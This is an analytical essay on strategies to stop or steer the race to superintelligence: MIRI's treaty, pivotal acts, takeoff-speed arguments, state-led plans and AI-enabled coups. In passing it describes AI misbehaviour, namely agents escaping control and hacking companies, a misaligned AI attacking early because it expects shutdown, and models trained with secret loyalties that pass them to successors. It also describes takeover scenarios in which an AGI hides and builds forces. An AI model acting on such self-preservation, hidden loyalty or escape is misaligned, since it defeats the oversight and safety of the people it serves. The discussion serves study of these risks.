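*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Soares and Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AI with human-level generality is "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence, because once computers can do a task, they usually go on to do it far better than people. Its example is Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. The example shows what the group expects, but it is limited evidence about scientific research because Go has fixed rules and an automatic score.

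Scher, Abecassis and colleagues warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that once AI can do AI research, a feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman systems in "months or a few years". That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, and the longer end might even count as slow by Christiano's definition. Even so, governments usually take much longer to negotiate.

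Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) rests on a claim that a gradual takeoff would not refute. They write, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's retrospective, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), described a series of visible warnings. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a nation state, and by July AI agents that had escaped control inside OpenAI were breaking into other companies. Believers in gradual progress had predicted warnings of this sort, but Yudkowsky and Soares took them as further reason for alarm.

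MIRI is therefore evidence that people could abandon pivotal acts without expecting a slow takeoff. Expecting a fast takeoff may even have pushed MIRI away from pivotal acts, because it leaves less time to check whether an AGI is safe to use. But MIRI is a single organisation and far more pessimistic about alignment than most of the field, so we can't infer from its reasons why more hopeful people lost interest.

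### What the treaty would forbid

The proposed treaty would stop AI development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first executive council, which could later admit other powerful countries. Its central rule would limit the total number of arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
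|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Free |

This limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Existing models could remain in use, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

To enforce the limit, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at half capacity would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Small groups could therefore experiment without inspectors, but could not secretly train a large model in any reasonable time.

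In his August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) assigned monitoring to a new international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Large data centres are easy to find, since companies boast about them and one with 50,000 chips uses as much power as a sizeable town. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because by his estimate about three factories make the crucial component. Small clusters are harder to find. Countries that suspected a hidden data centre could demand an inspection, and they would also rely on whistleblowers and their own intelligence services.

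The treaty also bans some AI research, which Scher called one of the plan's weaker points because it is hard to verify. It does so because better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power a given ability requires. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction every year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would fall below the ceiling in a little over four years. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested the true rate might be 60-fold, which would shorten this to about 13 months. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and intelligence work.

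The halt could last for decades. The drafters suggest lifting it only after alignment researchers have years of demonstrated success, experts agree that their methods work, and a globally monitored project is in place to proceed cautiously.

### The old aim in the hands of states

The halt keeps much of the 2017 plan. Bourgon still wrote of "ending the acute risk period", and the halt would provide the stable interval that MIRI had wanted an AGI to secure. It also fits the test that Raemon proposed in 2022, under which a delay counts as pivotal if it lasts as long as necessary. According to Bourgon's post, Soares and Yudkowsky think that humans should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability, and should first make some people much more intelligent. Arbital had listed such enhancement as a possible pivotal act. Under the new plan, it would happen during the halt.

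Unlike a pivotal act, an international halt does not require a laboratory to be far ahead of its rivals or to trust an AGI with a drastic task, so it avoids the two weakest premises of the argument for pivotal acts. But it depends on governments doing what MIRI had assumed they would not.

States also have a better claim to act, because they can lawfully regulate companies on their own territory and the countries that sign a treaty have consented to it. Bourgon proposed that governments that could not agree on a moratorium set up an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. This is close to Critch's view that humanity should have such means but AI developers should not hold them.

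But the mandate does not seem to be why MIRI turned to states. The drafters' reasons for giving the United States and China control are about power and convenience. They say the arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", and they want few decision-makers so that the agreement is easy to change. Other countries would live under rules they had no part in making, and the drafters expect the coalition to bring in reluctant ones, with sanctions if necessary, or to suppress their AI development.

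Arguments from consent became prominent well after MIRI changed its strategy, so they look more like support for a decision it had already made than a cause of it. When MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November 2026, Bourgon complained that the companies were racing ahead although "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it" (quoted in rcc 2026, *rcc's Shortform*). The same complaint would apply to a laboratory that secretly prepared to melt its rivals' chips, since the public never agreed to a pivotal act either.

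### Coercion and the chances of agreement

The treaty would still depend on force. If diplomacy and sanctions fail, countries could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. Yudkowsky had criticised Critch for being vague about violence, and this wording is open to the same criticism. Scher was more direct in his talk, where he included destroying infrastructure among the enforcement measures he considered, and Yudkowsky has publicly called for military strikes on rogue data centres. Such a strike could start a war if the target belonged to a nuclear power. The treaty also lacks a good way to deal with a violation by the United States or China, because no higher authority could enforce it against them.

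The drafters accept that governments could abuse the power to inspect chips and track researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company managed to build an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and they could limit any new powers by sharing control of them and keeping their scope narrow.

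In this reply, MIRI adopts the objection that OpenAI's founders and Christiano had raised, that whoever controls such a system could become a dictator. The objection is odd coming from MIRI, which thinks nobody is on track to align a superintelligence, in which case the result would be extinction rather than dictatorship. The argument is more persuasive to readers who are more optimistic about alignment, but they have less reason to accept decades of restrictions.

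The objection that a halt may be no more likely than the plan it replaced is harder to answer. The drafters concede that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and propose starting with modest steps that build confidence. They think a partial halt would achieve little, because an American pause might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries alone might last a couple of years.

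A failed attempt at a treaty would usually do less damage than a failed pivotal act. If negotiations collapsed, the world would be roughly where it was before, whereas a laboratory that misjudged its AGI could cause the catastrophe it meant to prevent. A treaty that broke down after several years would be more dangerous than failed negotiations. The drafters imagine leaders who suspect a secret project abroad and have to decide whether to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

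Political interest has grown since they wrote. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, though this is far short of a ban with inspectors. That month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

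The technical problem has meanwhile become harder. In 2025 Scher said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model, so a treaty could let people keep running existing models. He and the other drafters warned that once dangerous models existed, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how developers trained new ones, which would require much more invasive monitoring. If the hacking abilities that appeared in 2026 count as dangerous, any halt governments agree to now would have to be more coercive than the one MIRI drafted.

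## Vanessa Kosoy on fast takeoff and Seth Herd on slow takeoff

MIRI lost hope in alignment and gained some hope in governments within a few years, so it is hard to tell from its history how much takeoff speed alone mattered. Two other writers each assumed a particular speed and asked what a group with a working AGI should do. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, assumed a fast takeoff and looked for a less hostile alternative to a pivotal act. Seth Herd assumed a fairly slow takeoff and concluded that somebody would probably attempt a pivotal act anyway.

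### An uneven comparison

Kosoy thought critics such as Critch and Christiano were comparing "apples and oranges". They tended to assume a slow takeoff with many powerful actors. She asked what they would recommend if AI improved very quickly and one project became able to control everybody else.

Some advocates of gradual plans accept this criticism. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, which proposes stable coalitions of humans and AI systems, concedes that its story "may not help much" if a fast takeoff happens soon. The criticism is less fair to Critch, because most of the harms he lists begin years before takeoff.

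Kosoy agreed with *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that plans for pivotal acts look hostile and breed mistrust, and she thought they could provoke others to strike first. So someone can take a fast takeoff seriously and still object to pivotal acts. She called the evidence for a fast takeoff far from conclusive, but thought one likely enough to plan for.

The most cooperative answer would be a competent multinational project. Kosoy asked what a group should do if it could not create such a project but could build an aligned AI on its own.

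### Kosoy's commitments

Kosoy was surest of the commitment that the project should never make anyone predictably regret having supported it or having failed to oppose it. This gives a rival laboratory or a foreign government less reason to attack the project early. She thought this rule would be more or less enough in an ideal world, but she added more specific promises to make it tangible.

| Subject | Commitment | Exception |
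|---|---|---|
| Law | Obey international law, and local law where the two are consistent | To prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war or worse, and only as far as necessary |
| War | Stay out of international conflicts and don't upset the balance of power by supplying weapons | To prevent massive violations of international law and human rights |
| Persuasion | Use superhuman persuasion only with valid arguments for valid conclusions, and never against the listener's interests | None |
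| Compensation | Compensate any economy that the project disrupts | None |

The project could still do a great deal within the law, such as giving away cures for diseases and ageing or lobbying for reforms. Kosoy also wanted it to build utopian colonies in space and invite most people on Earth to move there. If a country lost valuable workers to the colonies, the project might send robots to replace them. Prisoners facing execution or serious mistreatment could also go, though she thought dropping this provision might be sensible, however unpleasant the result. A government that mistreats its prisoners could also regret not interfering with the project.

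Kosoy gives an example in which the project would be justified in breaking the law. If a laboratory is about to build an unaligned AI that would kill millions, and nobody can persuade it to stop or get the authorities to act in time, the project may sabotage the laboratory.

Readers found gaps in the commitments. One pointed out that the rule about regret would let the project punish people who had failed to support it, so two such projects would put a bystander in an impossible position. Kosoy agreed that the project must not make threats. Another reader asked how the AI should advise a North Korean soldier, who could defect and end up in a bad job abroad, or stay loyal and raise his children in North Korea. The promise to respect his interests does not settle which choice is better for him.

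The exception for catastrophes also leaves the project with much of the power of a pivotal act. Only the project judges whether a laboratory's AI is dangerous enough to sabotage. The laboratory's owners have no reason to regret having tolerated the project unless it misjudged the danger, in which case it has broken its main promise. Kosoy's commitments therefore do more to make the project less threatening than to give it a mandate.

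### The price in alignment

MIRI wanted an AI with no more ability than a pivotal act requires. Kosoy's plan does not have that restriction. Her AI has to find good plans that fit the commitments, so it must understand laws, predict what people will regret, and recognise when breaking a law is the only way to prevent a disaster.

Kosoy acknowledged that this assumes more about alignment than a narrow pivotal act does, but she did not see that as a disadvantage. She believed that a full superintelligence would be easier to align than a restricted one. Someone who shares MIRI's view faces an unpleasant choice, because the AI that is safest to build is also the least able to respect other people's rights.

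Kosoy expected the evidence that her AI was aligned to come from detailed mathematical theory, with computational experiments and other sciences supporting its assumptions. In another discussion, a writer hoped that Kosoy and a colleague would not decide by themselves that they had solved alignment and then build a superintelligence. She replied that she hoped to see one built on her approach or a later version of it, but only once the theory was much more developed and researchers had extensively validated its assumptions. A fast takeoff might leave no time to meet this demanding standard.

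### Acting without knowing the takeoff speed

A critic asked Kosoy what evidence could show in advance that takeoff would be fast, that one project could control the rest, and that the act would work. The critic suggested that a project could choose an act that would fail harmlessly if those beliefs were wrong. Otherwise, the project might have to rely on the kind of elaborate reasoning that led the mathematician John von Neumann to argue for a pre-emptive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union.

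This critic was not very worried about melting GPUs, since humanity would probably be doomed in a fast takeoff anyway. The critic was afraid of plans that would slightly improve the odds in a fast takeoff but do enormous harm in a world with many powerful actors. A full nuclear war, for example, would probably kill fewer than a billion people, and somebody might become convinced that starting one would prevent superhuman AI.

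Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on the probability of a fast takeoff. Without a pivotal act, humanity has a 10% chance of survival if takeoff is fast and an 80% chance if it is slow. Attempting the act in a slow takeoff starts a conflict that lowers the 80% to 60%. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, g the gain in survival when takeoff is fast, and h the loss when it is slow, then

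expected change in survival = p × g − (1 − p) × h

The act improves the overall odds only if p exceeds h / (g + h). The table shows the expected change in percentage points for three acts.

| Probability of fast takeoff | Raises survival from 10% to 50% if fast | Raises it from 10% to 15% if fast | Raises it from 10% to 15% if fast, harmless if slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −14 | −17.5 | +0.5 |
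| One in three | 0 | −11.7 | +1.7 |
| 60% | +16 | −5 | +3 |
| 90% | +34 | +2.5 | +4.5 |

The powerful act breaks even if the probability of a fast takeoff is one in three, while the weaker act does more harm than good unless that probability is above 80%. Christiano's old estimate for a fast takeoff was also one in three, but a fast takeoff in his sense would not necessarily leave one project in control.

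The table leaves out the harm Critch described, which a laboratory causes by planning the act, whatever the takeoff speed. If that harm is two percentage points at either speed, even the act that fails harmlessly is worth planning only when the probability of a fast takeoff is above 40%.

Kosoy replied that she only had to know in advance that her AI was aligned, not whether takeoff would be fast or even whether the AI would achieve its aims. If no emergency arose, it would obey the law and hand out medicine, so her plan resembles the act in the last column. Apart from the risk of misalignment, she saw nothing extremely destructive in her proposal. The critic accepted most of her guidelines for a world in which one actor could take control while following them, but could not imagine any evidence that we live in such a world.

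Another participant thought that the ability to carry out a pivotal act would be evidence of a fast takeoff, because a project whose AI can melt the world's GPUs must be in one. This is a good answer for acts that need very advanced technology, but not for cruder ones, such as starting a war or hacking into a rival's data centre, which people could attempt however slowly AI improved.

### Why a slow takeoff could make the act bloodier

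Herd expects cruder acts in a slow takeoff. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he assumes that somebody solves alignment. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders rather than serve humanity's values, because obedience seems easier to achieve and because the people who run AGI projects like having power.

In what Herd considers a realistically slow takeoff, such an AGI could not make tiny machines to melt GPUs. Its owners would have to hack into existing projects to sabotage them, then monitor the world closely to prevent new ones. The attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war. Private owners might also lose their nerve. A government would be more likely to try, but its attempt would carry a greater risk of nuclear war.

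If nobody tries, AGIs that can improve themselves spread to more and more owners. Eventually someone orders one to hide, build factories that build more factories, make itself more intelligent and then attack. It could prepare underground, or far from Earth if necessary. Herd compares the situation to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, where whoever attacks first probably wins. He thinks this favours the worst people, since decent ones hesitate to risk mass destruction.

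The risk of an attack rises with the number of owners. If each had an independent 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of ten years without an attack would be 74% with three owners, 40% with nine and 5% with thirty. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and deterrence has lasted far longer than ten years, so the threat of retaliation may keep each country's yearly chance of attacking well below 1%. But retaliation deters only an attacker who expects some of the victims' weapons to survive, and an AI that had secretly become far more capable might destroy them all. Herd thought humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely.

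One reader noticed a tension in the argument. If the first attacker wins, an early pivotal act should be feasible, because it would be the first attack. If the attacker can't stop others from building new AIs, it hasn't won. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, and that decent people may put it off until it becomes bloodier or somebody worse acts first. His answer works if the main obstacle is reluctance, but it means that slow takeoff makes the act more difficult and bloody rather than impossible. He later went further and concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spread, even if it was risky.

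*The three filters* questions whether a laboratory could hide a decisive lead long enough to take over the world. Anthropic announced its Mythos model publicly and in close consultation with the US government, and an executive order now asks companies to let the government review models before release, nominally on a voluntary basis. Even a successful takeover would leave the world with a "nightmare singleton", a single actor with power over everyone.

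Herd hoped that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI would see the danger and cooperate. They would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits of their AGI so that other governments would accept the moratorium. Like Kosoy, he wanted to give everyone else a reason not to resist. The people in charge would then use their AGI to work out how to give an AI good values, but they would still have to hurry to launch such an AI before a sociopath could take control of the project. So even a pivotal act that stopped every competitor might not provide the long period of reflection that MIRI wanted.

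### Whether defence could be enough

Steven Byrnes had reached a similar conclusion in 2022. In Herd's summary, Byrnes argues that misaligned AGIs could attack without restraint, chiefly by starting a full nuclear war, before people have had time to secure society and its computer networks. Herd considers this less likely than his own scenario because he expects developers to succeed in making AGIs follow orders. One careless developer could cause the disaster Byrnes describes, and one ruthless owner could cause Herd's. Neither requires a takeoff that lasts only days. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* likewise expected an AGI to destroy the world "within just a few years" unless a pivotal act or process was completed first.

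Eli Tyre described when this need would exist even if no project were far ahead. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* asks whether attackers have an advantage over defenders, and whether a small lead in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in resources. For example, if two AIs command fleets of drones and one is 1.5 times as intelligent as the other, how many extra drones does the less intelligent one need to match it? Tyre also asks how cheaply and quietly someone could develop the winning weapon.

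| Attackers or the more intelligent side have the advantage | The weapon is cheap or easy to hide | What could keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Defence by many aligned AIs |
| Yes | No | A ban that governments enforce |
| Yes | Yes | Preventing rivals from building the AI at all |

Nuclear weapons belong in the middle row. There is little defence against them except the threat of retaliation, but building them requires scarce uranium and a complicated industry, so governments have been able to limit their spread. Tyre contrasts them with Yudkowsky's example of tiny machines that an AI could develop for a few hundred dollars.

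Tyre thought the last row was the most likely. Attackers choose where to strike, so defenders have to be strong everywhere, and a single cheap weapon that favours attack is enough to defeat them. Even if defenders had the advantage when the first AI scientists appeared, a new generation a few months later could invent something that gave attackers the advantage.

A reader objected that wars rarely work out this way. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it quickly. German submarines did great damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but success at sea would not necessarily have won the war. Tyre was unsure what to make of this. Most aggressors want to take something from their victims rather than annihilate them, which may explain why overwhelming attacks are so rare in history. An AI that only wanted to eliminate future competitors would not have that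 reason to hold back.

The case for defence is stronger if the first hostile AIs are weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) suggests that a misaligned AI might attack early, despite poor odds, because it expects its developers to shut it down or because it overestimates itself. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about a model that knows its developers will replace it within months. Failed attacks would warn governments and give defenders practice, which would help Christiano's approach of making the world safer in small steps. This argument answers Byrnes better than Herd, though, because a human who owns an obedient AGI can wait.

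Defenders also need time between the warning and the serious attack. With several years, governments could regulate the most dangerous projects and companies could use aligned AIs to repair insecure software. If a new generation of AI arrives every few months, the repairs may be out of date before they are finished. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguished between choices that cause little harm and choices after which little harm occurs. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A laboratory that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause harm itself, but whether the world is safer depends on how well these defences work.

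### Less need or less feasibility

A survey of support alone could not show whether slow takeoff had led people to drop pivotal acts as unnecessary or as infeasible, but their other plans might. People who think pivotal acts unnecessary because they trust defence, deterrence and regulation can concentrate on those, while people who think them infeasible still need a substitute. Herd comes closer to thinking them infeasible, since he kept looking for a way to stop AGI from spreading.

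The distinction also affects what would bring supporters back. People who thought a pivotal act unnecessary have a direct reason to reconsider if they come to expect a fast takeoff, because their alternatives take time. They might also reconsider without changing their view of takeoff, for example if they learned of a cheap weapon with no good defence.

People who thought the act infeasible need to see a project with a large enough lead and an AI it can trust. A fast takeoff does not guarantee that lead, and it leaves less time to establish that trust. A coalition of governments with most of the world's computing power might make the act feasible even in a slow takeoff.

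If people came to expect a fast takeoff while the leading companies remained close together, support for pivotal acts might hardly recover. Those who had trusted in gradual defences would again see a need for such an act, but they would also see that nobody was far enough ahead to carry it out.

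## Plans for governments to hold a decisive lead

If no company is far enough ahead to stop the others, a government might create the necessary lead by merging the companies. Several plans since 2024, including this one, give states the job MIRI had expected a careful laboratory to do. Their authors all expect very rapid progress once AI can do AI research, so the plans give some idea of what people who expect a fast takeoff now recommend.

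### An American project with a two-year lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. In chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. By 2028 or 2029 a hundred million AGIs would be automating AI research and making a decade's progress in a year, and superintelligence would follow by 2030. That pace is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, but it would leave other countries very little time to catch up.

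In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compared superintelligence with the technology that won the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of that of the Iraqi army, then the world's fourth largest, and the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. If progress was fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. The leading country might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

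The lead would also allow time for caution. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of the takeoff to make sure its AI was safe, but a country only two months ahead could not. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. The United States would use its power to enforce the limits on everyone else and shut down any rogue superintelligence. Aschenbrenner considered an earlier treaty between equals fanciful, because if a few months' lead decides everything, either side can win by cheating.

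This plan is close to a pivotal act. It would take many steps, but it would end the danger from other people's AI for as long as the United States kept enforcing the rules. It also has the same order as MIRI's 2017 plan, in which a project gets ahead, devotes part of its lead to safety and uses the result to stop everyone else.

The project's claim to legitimacy rests on the American constitution. Aschenbrenner thought the chief executive of a private laboratory could use superintelligence to overthrow the government without needing the staff's help, since AI would have replaced most of them. He wanted Congress involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. This would give American voters some control over the project, but people in other countries would have none, even though the project would decide what they were allowed to build.

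*Situational Awareness* also argues that no private company could protect its models from Chinese spies, and that this alone is nearly enough to require a government project, so the switch from laboratory to state does not prove that the legitimacy objection had won. Aschenbrenner presented the project mainly as a forecast, not a recommendation. The forecast has done badly on politics, and the leading laboratories are still competing companies. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found the dated predictions more convincing for computing and energy than for political coalitions, and noted that commercial deals and looser export controls had gone against the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

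### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended an "entente" in which allied democracies jointly take the lead in AI, keep advanced chips from their adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that support them. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed, whatever one's ethics or politics, and contrary to America's security interests.

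Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which said that within one or two years, each generation of AI might be able to build the next without human help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei asked readers to imagine a new country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, that can take ten actions for every one that other countries take. Because each generation of AI helps to build its successor, whoever is in the lead might pull further ahead. His priority was to prevent an authoritarian state from building such AI first.

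He would therefore not sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres. Democracies would arm themselves with AI, and their intelligence services would weaken autocracies from within. If the coalition became dominant, it could contain the autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression.

This is further from a pivotal act than Aschenbrenner's plan, since it is meant to prevent conquest and tyranny and would not by itself stop a careless laboratory in California. To address that danger, Amodei relies on voluntary measures and laws, starting with transparency rules and adding stricter ones if the evidence becomes stronger. He also rejects the spirit of the necessity argument, writing that the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake leads in practice to a backlash. He counts AI companies among the possible abusers of AI, and thinks they mainly lack "the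 legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

He expects fast progress and still does not think private companies have the right to act for everyone. But he runs such a company, so he could hardly have written anything else. A writer in the magazine *Current Affairs* criticized his confidence in democratic states, objecting that he divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and that he is handing a terrible power to the American military under its current president.

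### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, started from a similar forecast and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They imagined 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They thought developers who let this process run at full speed would probably lose control of it.

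"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that no great power would let a rival try to monopolise superintelligence. If the rival lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dictate terms to everyone else. An American project in the desert would be visible from space, and many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and still wouldn't keep out spies. Any attempt at a monopoly would therefore invite sabotage, and fear of sabotage should deter countries from trying. The paper called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other.

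The sabotage could start with spying and secret tampering that spoils a model during training. If that failed, a state might openly attack data centres or power plants, first with computer code and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to agree on these stages in advance so that nobody would mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also wanted data centres built far from cities.

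They distinguished their strategy from a pivotal act, which they described as a plan for somebody, possibly a private group, to melt all the GPUs. They also said they were no more advocating attacks than Cold War strategists had advocated nuclear war. They did not expect the standoff to last for decades. In their hopeful scenario, relations between the powers improve, and a slow, jointly supervised project eventually builds a superintelligence. By Raemon's test for delays, the whole sequence might count as pivotal, although no single act of sabotage would.

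The strategy is also quite close to what Critch wanted, and its acknowledgements include him. It proposes "joint off-switches" held by several states, much like his Idea A. However, its claim to legitimacy is based on self-defence. Nobody consents to having a data centre destroyed, and smaller countries have no part in deciding which projects are too dangerous.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but doubts that it could do more than slow AI down. It also warns of escalation, because only the threat of missiles would remain if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage. Another problem is that in a fast takeoff, a project moving ten times as fast as today's would make two and a half years of progress in the three months a state might need to detect it and decide what to do.

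| | *Situational Awareness* | Amodei | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pace | A decade of AI progress in a year | AI may soon build its own successors, and the leader may pull away | A decade of AI progress in a year, possibly faster |
| Who acts | The United States, with allies | A coalition of democracies | Any great power that feels threatened |
| What happens to rivals | They accept a deal or face American enforcement | They lose access to chips and face a stronger coalition | They lose any project that seems to be seeking a monopoly |
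| Claim to legitimacy | Elected government, with checks and balances | Democracy, with limits on its own use of AI | Self-defence |
| Pivotal act? | Nearly | Only in part | Not the sabotage alone, but perhaps the whole sequence |

### How a few people could seize power with AI

Moving the lead from a company to a government answers the complaint that a private group has no mandate, but it does much less about the danger that whoever controls the AI will use it to rule. OpenAI's founders and Christiano had expressed that worry in a few sentences. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, developed it at length. According to Forethought's summary, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

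People who seize power have always needed a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to go to work, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. An AI better than human experts at strategy, hacking and designing weapons could replace these people, and leaders could make it loyal to themselves alone. If a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. If AI reduces that number to five, the chance rises to 77%.

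The loyalty could also be secret. Someone inside an AI project could train a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helps to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them, until armies and ministries have themselves installed systems that will side with the plotter at the decisive moment.

A plotter may need neither kind of loyalty in advance if only a few people can use the best AI. Senior figures in a company or government could spend months using it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons while everyone else had much weaker AI. Davidson and colleagues expect such people to gain power gradually until they can stage a coup. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Wiblin (2025) and Davidson discussed three forms such a coup might take. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build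 its own army, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* added that a human coup would make it easier for AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the seizure of power, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. A small team carrying out a pivotal act in secret would have the same problem.

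### Why a faster takeoff makes this worse

Davidson worked mainly on takeoff speeds before he turned to coups, according to episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). He and Wiblin counted automated AI research and the speed at which AI improves among the factors that make a coup more likely.

Fast progress widens the gap between insiders and the public. Suppose a laboratory uses each new model for three months before releasing it. If capability doubles every year, the insiders' model is about 1.2 times as capable as the public's. If it doubles every month, the insiders' model is eight times as capable. This gap can grow even if rival laboratories stay close together, because safety tests and official approval take time however fast the research goes. Fierce competition might shorten the delay, but a single government project would have no domestic competitor to force a release.

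The checks on power are slow too. A legislature may need months to hold hearings and pass a law, and auditors have to check a model for secret loyalties before its successor replaces it. An army could introduce AI unit by unit if takeoff lasted decades, which would give people time to discover and correct abuses, but in a one-year takeoff it might have to hand over much of its work to AI before anyone has written the rules, for fear that an enemy will automate first.

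Automated research also leaves fewer people who could expose wrongdoing. In a laboratory with thousands of human researchers, many people could notice that something is wrong and tell a journalist. If AI does the research, only a small group may know what the best model can do.

The power-concentration objection is stronger if takeoff is fast, whereas the complaint about mandates is about equally strong at any speed. Someone who goes back to expecting a fast takeoff has more reason to want a pivotal act, but also more reason to fear whoever carries it out. Their support might therefore not return, even if they lost it because they had come to expect a slower takeoff.

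People who expect a fast takeoff to give somebody the power to rule may instead prefer that a group they trust gets it first. OpenAI's founders thought this way about DeepMind, and Amodei and Aschenbrenner think this way about China.

### Replies from the defenders

Aschenbrenner replies that Americans already live with this danger, since the US military could seize power today if it wanted to. He credits centuries-old laws, courts and customs with preventing this, along with generals who refuse to obey illegal orders. By contrast, he says, the special arrangements for governing AI laboratories ["collapsed the first time they were tested"].

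Every government so far has needed people to carry out its orders, and a loyal AI workforce would remove that safeguard. *Situational Awareness* makes this point about China, where an obedient robot army would end coups and popular rebellions. An American robot army would be no harder to command. The US Constitution's long record comes from a time when the safeguard was in place.

Amodei accepts much of this. He warns that AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could get around its usual safeguards, some of which are already weakening. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and he wants more than a handful of people to control any drone army, perhaps with oversight from outside the executive branch. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which Christiano named in 2022 as a normal remedy for concentrated power, can control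 AI companies.

But Amodei does not think democracies can avoid the danger by holding back. He argues that only a comparably powerful AI could defend a country against an autocracy's drones and hackers, so a democracy that declined to compete would be at somebody else's mercy. He also thinks a balance of power would not be enough, since several equally strong states could each use AI to repress their own people. That is a serious gap in the case for deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address it by suggesting that states could give every citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could use or lease the share, so people whose labour AI had replaced would still have something to withhold.

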